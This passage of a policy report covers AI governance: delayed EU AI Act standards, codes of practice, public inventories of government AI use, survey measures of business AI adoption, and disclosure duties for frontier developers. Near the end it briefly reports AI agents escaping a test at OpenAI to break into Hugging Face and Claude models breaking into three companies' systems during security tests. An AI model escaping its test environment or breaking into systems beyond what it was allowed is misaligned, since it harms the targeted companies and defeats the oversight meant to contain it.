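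Much of the disagreement is about whether a given duty needs a standard. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, so its absence makes compliance riskier and more expensive, but not impossible. Delaying the accuracy duty lost little protection, because inspectors had nothing to measure accuracy against. But inspectors can roughly check, even without a standard, whether a company keeps logs or gives employers written instructions on a tool's limits. Legislators could have let such duties start on time wherever an authority existed, but they chose one delay for everything, which is simpler for companies to follow.

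Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the adopted dates are fixed and warns companies not to plan on another extension. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with a final date as a backstop. Under that plan, any company represented on the standards committee would have gained time by disputing minor wording, whereas a fixed date keeps some pressure on the drafters. Preparation time is still tight because the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor products after sale, and the first duties begin three months later.

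### What else a government can do when standards are missing

As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Under a recital in the Act, the Commission should first consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex (Springlex, 2024). In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but might issue guidance to fill gaps. The Commission missed its own guideline date, so it seems unlikely that it could write an accuracy specification much faster than the committee.

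The EU took a different approach to general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and finished it in July 2025, after less than a year. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks each company to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do and to state which level of risk it will accept. An inspector can then check whether the company kept to its own limits. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too loose, but companies still set the limits themselves, much as providers of high-risk systems will probably choose their own accuracy levels.

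Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies can rely on the code to show compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make the code generally valid across the EU. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Separate guidance documents can also conflict. Digital Policy Alert reports that in February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines.

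| Instrument | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity | Slow |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | The Commission needs the same scarce expertise |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Knowledge of how the Commission reads the law | Courts may read it differently |
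| Code of practice | Independent experts, with company input | A recognised way to show compliance | Companies set their own limits and can refuse to sign |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Companies had to begin complying, so officials could see which questions they asked and which duties confused them, which they couldn't have learned by postponing the law. Some companies might ignore duties that carry no fine, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so most large companies that comply are probably doing so for other reasons. A grace period suits duties that companies understand but have not finished preparing for. It does little for a requirement such as "appropriate accuracy", because companies still don't know what the threshold is.

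Colorado shows the risk of postponing a vague law without deciding who will make it clearer. Its 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 a special session moved the start from February to 30 June 2026. The delay gave them one more regular session to rewrite the law, but it did not make "reasonable care" any easier to check. The EU had at least chosen drafters and listed ten topics for them to cover.

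### Tests that nobody had built

All of these instruments depend on somebody knowing how to run the tests. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research. They found many duties that relied on immature or nonexistent tools, and sorted the gaps into four areas.

- **Data.** The EU Act wants data sets with suitable statistical properties and attention to bias, but researchers had no agreed definition of fairness. Language models could leak personal information under attack, and no robust method prevented it.
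- **Computation.** The EU and the United States wanted to know about models trained with very large amounts of computation. Nobody could verify from outside that such a training run was happening.
- **Models.** For many kinds of risk, no evaluation existed. Where one did, it was often unclear whether it measured the right thing.
- **Outputs.** China required recommendation services to follow "mainstream values", but no technique made a model do so reliably. Watermarks for AI-generated content were improving, while detecting content without a watermark remained hard.

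The survey is a position paper arguing for more research, and it covers five documents, including a non-binding American blueprint and the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. It also sets a high standard in places. A regulator can punish a company that skipped obvious precautions without having a method that guarantees privacy. The missing definition of fairness is only partly a technical problem, because choosing a measure is a political decision, which New York City's legislators made themselves.

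Since 2024, the supply of checkable guidance has improved most for evaluating models. The UK's AI Security Institute has released Inspect, free software that lets different teams run the same evaluation and compare results. Such tools make tests repeatable, but they don't show whether a good score means a model is safe or where the limit should be. There is also still no European standard for the "standardised protocols" in the EU AI Act.

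Methods for marking AI-generated content have progressed enough for the EU to require their use. Providers of new systems have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December. An authority can check this by generating an image and looking for the mark. The requirement doesn't address people who use tools that leave no mark.

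Verification of training runs has progressed the least. The 2024 survey mentioned chips that would report or limit their own computations, but no AI law yet relies on them, so New York and the EU still have to trust what developers report.

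## Counting where AI is used

A standard for hiring software helps an inspector only if she knows which employers use such software. Governments can find out where people use AI by making organisations list their systems, or by surveying a sample of organisations and scaling up the answers. A list shows officials which organisations use AI, but it includes only the systems that somebody reported. A survey reaches organisations that would never file a report, though its answers are confidential. The US Census Bureau can publish the share of finance firms that use AI, but the law stops it from telling a regulator which firms they are.

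Most of the lists so far cover governments' own systems. Governments can require reports from their agencies more easily than from companies. They also have a good reason to start with agencies, because people can't go elsewhere when an agency uses AI to decide on their benefits.

### What US agencies must list

In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. When Stanford researchers looked for the lists in 2022, roughly half of the agencies required to publish one had not done so. The Government Accountability Office later compared the lists of 23 civilian agencies with the government's instructions and told 15 of them to add required information and make their data follow those instructions.

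The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes those instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. Agencies must list systems they are developing, buying, testing or fully using, and any they have retired since the previous list. An AI feature inside a larger program also counts.

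The form has up to 23 general fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the supplier, the data behind it, whether it involves personal information, and which demographic variables it uses. If a system is in full use and the agency considers it "high-impact", there are nine more questions on topics such as testing, independent review, staff training and whether people can appeal against a result.

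The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from filing, and the other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies can report 20 everyday uses collectively, including summarising long reports, writing code and unlocking phones by face recognition. They may also keep an entry off the public version if freedom-of-information law would let them withhold it, but OMB forbids them to do this to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

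Agencies that use no AI must say so on their websites, which lets outsiders distinguish them from agencies that have not completed the required reporting.

OMB checks the submissions against its required fields, so its review can find missing entries but not systems that nobody reported.

### How much the federal total grew

The inventory that OMB published in April 2026 has 3,611 entries. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth, which implies about 2,130 entries in 2024. The two totals for 2024 differ, probably because agencies added entries after OMB first published its count.

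Even the lower figure overstates the growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, largely without using more AI. A spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had started to include research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 50%.

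The entries also differ in what they represent. Only 1,818 of them, about half, are on trial or in full use. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata, occasionally more than once, while others that had the same software left it out. Agencies can report everyday uses collectively, and these may involve thousands of people. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot.

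Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, thinks that better reporting and new uses both contributed to the rise. That seems right, but nobody can reliably tell how much of it came from each, because several agencies don't give their entries permanent identifiers, so a renamed entry looks like a new system.

### When a label brings extra work

Of everything in the inventory, the high-impact label matters most to the public, and agencies have the strongest reason to omit it. By 3 April 2026, they had to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact systems or stop using them. Several agencies changed their lists around that time, some by adding detail and some by removing the label.

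The definition had already become narrower. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the current rules cover AI that serves as the principal basis for one. Wirtschafter matched 207 entries that carried the older label to entries in the new list and found that 32 had lost it. Nine of those were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. Another 110 entries fall into a new category for systems that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

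Offices interpret the definition of "high-impact" differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement tended to decide that a system was not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, kept the label on systems even while noting that staff did not act on the output alone. Two offices in the Department of Justice gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been used to help decide who can leave prison early.

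Agencies also left out information about systems they did label high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of those in use lacked some of the required details on safeguards, counting those where the agency wrote that the work was "in process". This doesn't show whether the safeguards themselves are missing, but it does show that an agency could leave the questions unanswered and keep the system running.

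### New York City's list

New York City has had to publish a list of its "algorithmic tools" every year since 2020, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Under the current law, whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, each agency reports every tool it used at least once in the previous calendar year, with a description and its purpose. The city's technology office, in NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), explains that a tool belongs on the list if it meets three tests:

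- it uses machine learning, prediction or a similar kind of data analysis;
- it makes or helps to make decisions about policies or how to carry them out;
- those decisions materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests.

Alex Foard, an official in the technology office, told the City Council that some of the tools on the city's list are not AI and that some of the city's AI does not count as a tool, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024).

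| Year | Agencies reporting tools | Tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

For 2025, 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported no tools, including the Department of Buildings. State auditors had earlier discovered that the department had a tool for finding defects in outside walls, but it was not on the list. When council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about it at a 2024 hearing, Foard replied that each agency decides what to report and certifies that its report is complete, and that "we accept that certification" (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). The wall tool may fail one of the three tests, but outsiders can't find out because the department does not have to explain why it reported no tools.

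The Department of Environmental Protection listed its use of a free version of Google's Gemini to draw the icon for a noise-complaint app. That use probably doesn't materially affect anyone's rights, so agencies seem to list some uses they don't need to and omit others they should include.

In August 2026 the State Comptroller published a follow-up to his 2023 audit of New York City's AI governance. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that he found the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and was relying on agencies to report on themselves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, and that there was still no agreement on what counts as AI. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that the latest list had a record number of tools.

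Agencies could list a record number of tools and still leave out most of what they use, so the record doesn't settle the auditors' concerns. The list allows a partial check because it gives the date an agency first used each tool. If an agency first used a tool in 2018 but the tool first appears on the 2025 list, the agency reported it late. Counting such cases every year would show how much of the list's growth comes from late reporting.

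### New York State, Britain and the EU

New York State's first inventory of its AI use listed 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The director of the office in charge guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". The state asked only for AI that "directly impacts the public", and Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists thought agencies could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a program that ranks grant applications. The state would not say how many agencies had submitted anything or how many entries it had withheld.

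California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs.

The British government's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. A department fills in a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record describes how the tool works, the data it uses, who is responsible and how staff oversee it. These records are more detailed than a line in a spreadsheet, but they take time to write. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by that January.

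The EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment or credit scoring to enter them in a public EU database before putting them on the market. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems, and they may not use one that its provider has failed to register. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public can't see. These duties start in December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for such high-risk systems.

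Private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to register. If 5,000 employers buy the same recruitment software, the database will have one entry for it. The database will therefore show which systems are on sale but very little about where people use them, though an inspector could look up the provider and ask for its customer list.

| List | Who files | What they must enter | What is left out |
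|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Civilian agencies | All AI uses, including trials and systems in development | Defence, intelligence, most research |
| UK records | Central government departments and some other public bodies | Tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | Internal tools |
| EU database | Providers; public bodies that use the systems | High-risk systems in listed areas | Use by private companies |
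| New York City list | City agencies | Tools that pass the three tests | AI with no material effect on the public |

### Estimating what a list leaves out

Comparing a list with another source can show roughly how much the list is missing. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

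Suppose agencies report 200 AI systems, and an auditor who searches the government's purchase records finds 100, of which 40 are among the 200. These numbers are invented. Agencies reported 40% of the systems that the auditor found. If they also reported 40% of all systems, the total is

N = (200 × 100) ÷ 40 = 500

The two sources together contain 200 + 100 − 40 = 260 different systems, so about 240 would be on neither. The overlap is small, so chance also affects the estimate, and the usual margin of error for the total runs from about 390 to 600 systems.

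The bigger problem is that the formula assumes a system's appearance in one source doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. For AI systems this will often be false. An expensive system with a formal contract shows up in the purchase records, and the agency's reporting officer has probably heard of it. A free chatbot that a caseworker opened in her browser is likely to be missing from both sources.

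To see how much this matters, suppose that 250 systems went through purchasing and that agencies reported 40% of them, or 100. The other 100 reported systems must then be ones that never went through purchasing. The true total depends on what share of that second group agencies reported:

| Share of unpurchased systems that agencies report | Unpurchased systems | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 750 |
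| 40% | 250 | 500 |
| 80% | 125 | 375 |

The auditor would see the same 200, 100 and 40 in every row and calculate 500 each time. The top row seems the most likely, so such estimates will usually be too low. The bottom row could happen if staff thought of bought software as the supplier's responsibility and reported only what they had built themselves.

Matching errors have the opposite effect. If some systems have different names in the two sources and the auditor recognises only 30 of the 40 matches, the estimate rises to 667. The auditor must also apply the list's definition of AI to the purchase records. If 20 of the 60 unmatched purchases do not meet that definition, the estimate falls to 400.

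Zou compared New York State's AI inventory with contract records and public reports. The contract records showed that the State Police and the homeland security department both used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but the inventory listed it only for homeland security. The inventory also omitted the face recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010 and the chatbots of at least seven county social services departments. These examples prove that the inventory is incomplete, but they can't be used to estimate how incomplete, because a journalist looking for omissions will find more of them than a random search would.

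Comparisons like this are possible only if both sources describe systems in a way that lets them be matched. New York City's law makes matching harder because agencies don't have to report contract terms, subcontractors or the amount they paid, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024).

### Surveying companies

No government has a list of the private companies that use AI, so officials depend on surveys. The most useful American one is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the National Academies, the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses from nearly all US employers outside farming and splits them into six panels. The panels take turns, so each business answers every 12 weeks for a year and new results can come out every two weeks.

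A sample of this size makes chance errors small. If 10,000 firms answered in one round and 18% said they used AI, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point either way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* explains that the Bureau adjusts for businesses that don't reply but does not edit the answers it receives. If an owner answers "no" because she doesn't know that her accounting software contains AI, that error stays in the results.

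When the survey added a question on AI in autumn 2023, it asked whether the business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed the wording to "in any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, gives marketing, organising tax information and brainstorming new products as examples of uses the old wording left out.

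| Date | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | |
| Early 2024 | 4.6% | |
| September 2025 | 10% | |
| November 2025 | | 17–18% |
| Early May 2026 | | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | | 22% |

### Why the two series don't join

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the near doubling of reported AI use in two months of autumn 2025 to the new question, which picked up existing uses in administration, finance and other functions. The sixfold rise in these figures over less than three years includes that jump, so it probably overstates the growth in AI use.

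We can't reliably correct the old figures from a single changeover, when the new figure was 17.3% and the old one 10%. Multiplying every old figure by 1.73 would put AI use in September 2023 at 6.4%, while adding the difference of 7.3 points would put it at 11%. Multiplying assumes that the two kinds of use grew in proportion, and adding assumes that the share of firms using AI only in other functions never changed. Neither assumption seems likely, and we don't know which is closer to the truth.

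This affects even simple questions, such as whether adoption is speeding up. On the old question, the rate rose by about three percentage points a year. On the new one, it rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, or six points a year. Adoption therefore appears to have sped up in percentage points but slowed in relative terms, from growth of about 64% a year to about 35%. Because the two questions measure different things, neither comparison is conclusive.

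The Bureau also added a longer set of AI questions, covering 15 business functions, from November 2025 to February 2026. These questions may have reminded some owners of uses they had forgotten, which would explain part of the jump, though the rate did not fall back after the extra questions ended.

To join the old and new series properly, the Bureau would have to use the old wording for a random half of the sample and the new wording for the other half in the same weeks, ideally several times. Doing this now would still help a little by showing whether the ratio of 1.73 has held.

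The broader question seems to produce consistent answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that around the turn of the year firms expected the rate of AI use to reach 22% within six months. It reached that level in July.

### What the counts don't measure

The Census figure counts every firm equally, and most firms are very small. When the working paper weighted firms by number of employees, the rate rose from 18% to 32%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026) gives rates of 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, against about 14% in retail. The weighted figure of 32% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, not the share who use it themselves.

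A yes-or-no question about AI use doesn't measure how much people use it. A law firm where one partner tried a chatbot last week and one that drafts every contract with a chatbot would both answer yes. The federal inventory has the same weakness, and New York City's usually does too, although one city agency reported that its chatbot averages 2,100 requests a day. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* estimates the number of software licences for each category of everyday use. Licences are a crude measure, since many people never open the software they have a licence for, but they can distinguish 50 users from 5,000. Developers' usage logs would be a far better measure if governments could see them.

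Officials need to know how much AI use has grown to work out incident rates, but a survey like the Census Bureau's can miss most of that growth. If the share of firms using AI rises by a fifth and each firm uses it five times as much, total use grows sixfold, but the survey will show only the rise in the share of firms.

The counts also give little information about how far an AI system acts without a person. New York City added a field on this for 2025. The children's services agency, for example, described one tool as "informative", another as "supervised" and a third as "monitored". The city now also asks agencies how often they use each tool. Neither the old nor the new Census question distinguishes software that suggests a reply to a customer from software that sends the reply and issues a refund.

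A regulator with a few inspectors also needs to know which entries in the city's list involve high stakes, and the total of 86 doesn't show that. The tool that children's services described as informative ranks active investigations by the likelihood that a child will suffer severe harm. Staff can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and the ranking determines which ones. The tool takes up one row in the list, as does the icon for the noise app.

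### Ways to improve the counts

A government could record AI systems when it buys them instead of relying on officials to remember what they use. The purchase form would include a question about whether the product contains AI. Answering yes would create an entry with a permanent number, and the agency would complete the entry later. The finance office could refuse to pay invoices without that number. This costs little, and auditors could use the number to match purchase records with the entries.

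Purchasing records would not capture all AI use. Contractors had a part in 72% of the federal systems in full use whose developers are known, so the records might reveal about that share. Agencies built the rest in-house. The records would also miss free tools, such as the one used to make New York City's app icon. Suppliers often add AI to software that an agency bought years ago, and a purchase form will not show this unless contracts require suppliers to report such changes.

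Other systems come through subcontractors or grant recipients. New York's children and family services office had publicised a subcontractor's AI for monitoring and training caseworkers, but the system was missing from the inventory. The state's criminal justice agency, whose grants help counties buy police technology, told Zou that it does not track the AI its grants pay for. A purchasing rule would also have to cover subcontractors and grant recipients.

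**Common definitions.** Agencies would report more consistently if they had examples from their own field, which Langevin suggested for New York State along with a clearer definition of what to report. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that an official can more easily judge whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one. Asking only whether AI is part of a decision would cover many more systems, including some that hardly matter, so the extra duties would have to be light for most of them.

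Each improvement to a definition makes the new figures incomparable with the old ones, as happened when the Census Bureau improved its definition. Agencies could reduce this problem by labelling their entries under both the old and new definitions for a year. For the 445 high-impact entries, this would have taken modest work and shown how many systems lost the label because the rule changed.

**Spot checks.** Checking a random sample of agencies avoids the main weakness of capture-recapture, because a system's chance of being checked does not depend on whether somebody reported it. The checker picks offices at random, looks at every system in them and counts how many are on the list. If agencies had reported 200 systems, and the sampled offices had 80 systems with 32 of them on the list, the coverage would be 40% and the estimated total 500, by the same calculation as before. With only 80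 systems checked, the total could lie anywhere between about 390 and 680, and the range would be wider if some offices report much better than others.

New York City may soon have staff who could visit agencies to check their reports. The City Council has required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and set up a process for public complaints. It was due to open by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little beyond six posts in the budget. Six people could not visit all 58 agencies every year and do their other work, but they could visit eight or ten. Including some of the 39 agencies that reported no tools would help check whether those reports were accurate.

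A penalty for leaving systems out works only if somebody is likely to notice the omission. Suppose the safeguards for a high-impact system cost an agency $50,000 and auditors find one omission in 20. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million for reporting the system to be cheaper than omitting it. If auditors found one in four, a penalty above $200,000 would be enough. Officials also worry about their reputations and about breaking the law, so smaller penalties may be enough, but paying for spot checks before raising fines seems the better approach.

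Fines also make less sense inside a government, where they move public money from one department to another. The EU's ban on public bodies using unregistered high-risk systems is a better model, because the office that failed to register a system loses the use of it. But switching off an unlisted system that schedules ambulances could hurt people who had nothing to do with the omission, so an authority would need to allow a short period to register it. It should also let agencies add forgotten systems without punishment before a check begins. Otherwise an official who finds an old, unreported system has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

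## Getting information that only AI developers hold

OpenAI's servers record what people ask ChatGPT, and no government survey or list of systems contains that record. The developers of the most widely used models hold four kinds of information that officials need and can't get elsewhere:

- usage logs, which show how many people use a model, where, and for what;
- attempts at misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and the accounts the company closed because of them;
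- results of safety tests, including tests of versions that the public never gets to use;
- the company's own use of its models, which can begin long before release.

Official statistics can partly replace only the first of these. The US Census Bureau can ask a bakery whether it uses AI, but the owner doesn't know most of what her staff typed into a chatbot. People don't report planned fraud in surveys, and nobody outside a company sees what it does with an unreleased model. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face could see intruders on its servers, but only OpenAI had the record of what the agents had done before the break-in.

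Developers lack some information about their own AI systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that European Commission vice-president Virkkunen said AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company that lets people download a model also has no logs of what they do with it afterwards.

### The case for monitoring by governments

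The idea that governments should measure AI routinely comes largely from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly from occasional meetings of experts. They proposed that governments continuously test the AI systems on sale, follow research progress, track spending on AI by industry, and count cases of harm nationally. Outsiders could do some of the work, but governments would set the goals and keep the core data.

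Whittlestone and Clark's best example was a 2019 test of more than a hundred face recognition systems by NIST, the US standards institute. It found large differences in how well the systems worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce results like this continuously instead of once.

A footnote limits the proposal to what an ordinary customer could buy, and governments would not seek privileged access to company information. They could still find bias in face recognition by testing the product, but they could not find out how many people tried to misuse a chatbot or what a company does with a model it hasn't released.

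Later proposals went further. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) calls on governments to connect information on how people use models and the products built on them with information on incidents and effects. Otherwise, an official who sees online fraud rise can't tell whether AI contributed. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection. It argues that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

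Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund its own measurement, designed around commercial interests. This has partly come true, since the best-known figures on what people do with chatbots come from OpenAI and Clark's company.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic described its method in a 2024 paper on a system called Clio. Its model, Claude, summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. The system drops groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic's analysts can then see, for example, that many people ask for help debugging websites, without reading what any one person wrote.

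To test Clio, Anthropic generated about 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This shows the steps work on clean data, but it is weaker evidence of how well they work on real conversations, which shift between topics. Nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on real conversations.

In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Software removed personal details from a sample of about a million conversations, and a language model then classified the messages, so no researcher read them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Over 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

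These figures depend heavily on whose conversations the company includes. OpenAI's study covered consumer accounts, not business ones. If, for illustration, business accounts sent a quarter as many messages as consumers, all of them for work, the share of messages unrelated to work would fall from 73% to 58% (73 of every 125). Anthropic's first Economic Index, in February 2025, covered only free and individual paid accounts and found that users handed over a task entirely in 43% of cases. In September, Anthropic added business customers who connect their software directly to Claude, and the share for those customers was 77%. An official who used the first edition to plan for job losses would have missed the customers most likely to cause them.

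OpenAI also excluded people who had opted out of letting it train on their messages, and accounts that it had banned. Leaving out banned accounts makes sense in a study of ordinary use, but it removes much of the misuse that a regulator would ask about first. Clio's published results can also miss misuse because they leave out groups below a minimum size, such as five people asking for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic can run Clio differently for its own investigations, and used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, but the public learns of such cases only when the company chooses to describe them.

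Companies also choose which figures to release and when. They have a reason to emphasise useful and harmless uses, though they can also be biased towards emphasising danger. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that when people in the industry warned that AI might wipe out humanity, Virkkunen said such statements could be part of the marketing.

Most developers publish far less than these two studies report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information, such as how much people use a model, in which countries, and which governments have the largest contracts. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Usage, its effects, training data and training computation were among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95,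 while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

The fall overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure, because the researchers replaced many of the items and added new companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. The index also gives companies credit for disclosures without checking whether they are true. Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of these topics, and ask whether governments should step in.

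### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require some disclosure from AI developers. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heaviest duties for large developers (those with over $500 million in yearly revenue). The table lists the documents that SB 53 requires. New York requires nearly the same documents, plus one more.

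| Document | Who must produce it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone |
| Transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Anyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | State officials |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | State officials |
| Disclosure statement (New York only) | Large developers | State officials, who publish a list of those that filed |

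California relies mainly on publication, while similar rules in the EU AI Act require companies to disclose directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies look for mistakes, which helps a state with few technical staff. But companies can remove information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

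The summaries of internal risk are the only regular source of information on what companies do with unreleased models. California lets each company set its own timetable for them, provided the timetable is reasonable and the company tells the state in writing. In New York, companies must submit them quarterly unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Under both laws, the summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk, so a company doesn't have to report how many employees use an unreleased model or how much of its research the model does.

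Neither law requires anyone to verify these documents. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That should deter outright lies, although the state would probably discover one only if an employee came forward. The public has learned nothing yet from the confidential filings, since California's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. That report will contain only anonymised totals.

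New York's extra document, the disclosure statement, mostly identifies the company. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the developer's business names, its offices in the state and, if it is privately held, the names of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The statement does not include the number of New Yorkers who use the developer's models.

### What the EU has asked for

Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information that developers would rather not publish. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Office can also require a provider to reduce risks, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

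The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

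Most of those companies may have received no questions about safety. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The Commission sent one, about training data and copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The other covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release, and the Commission didn't name its recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them.

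The summer's incidents then led the AI Office to ask more specific questions. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according to officials in July, both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard. In Anthropic's case, Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. By October, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

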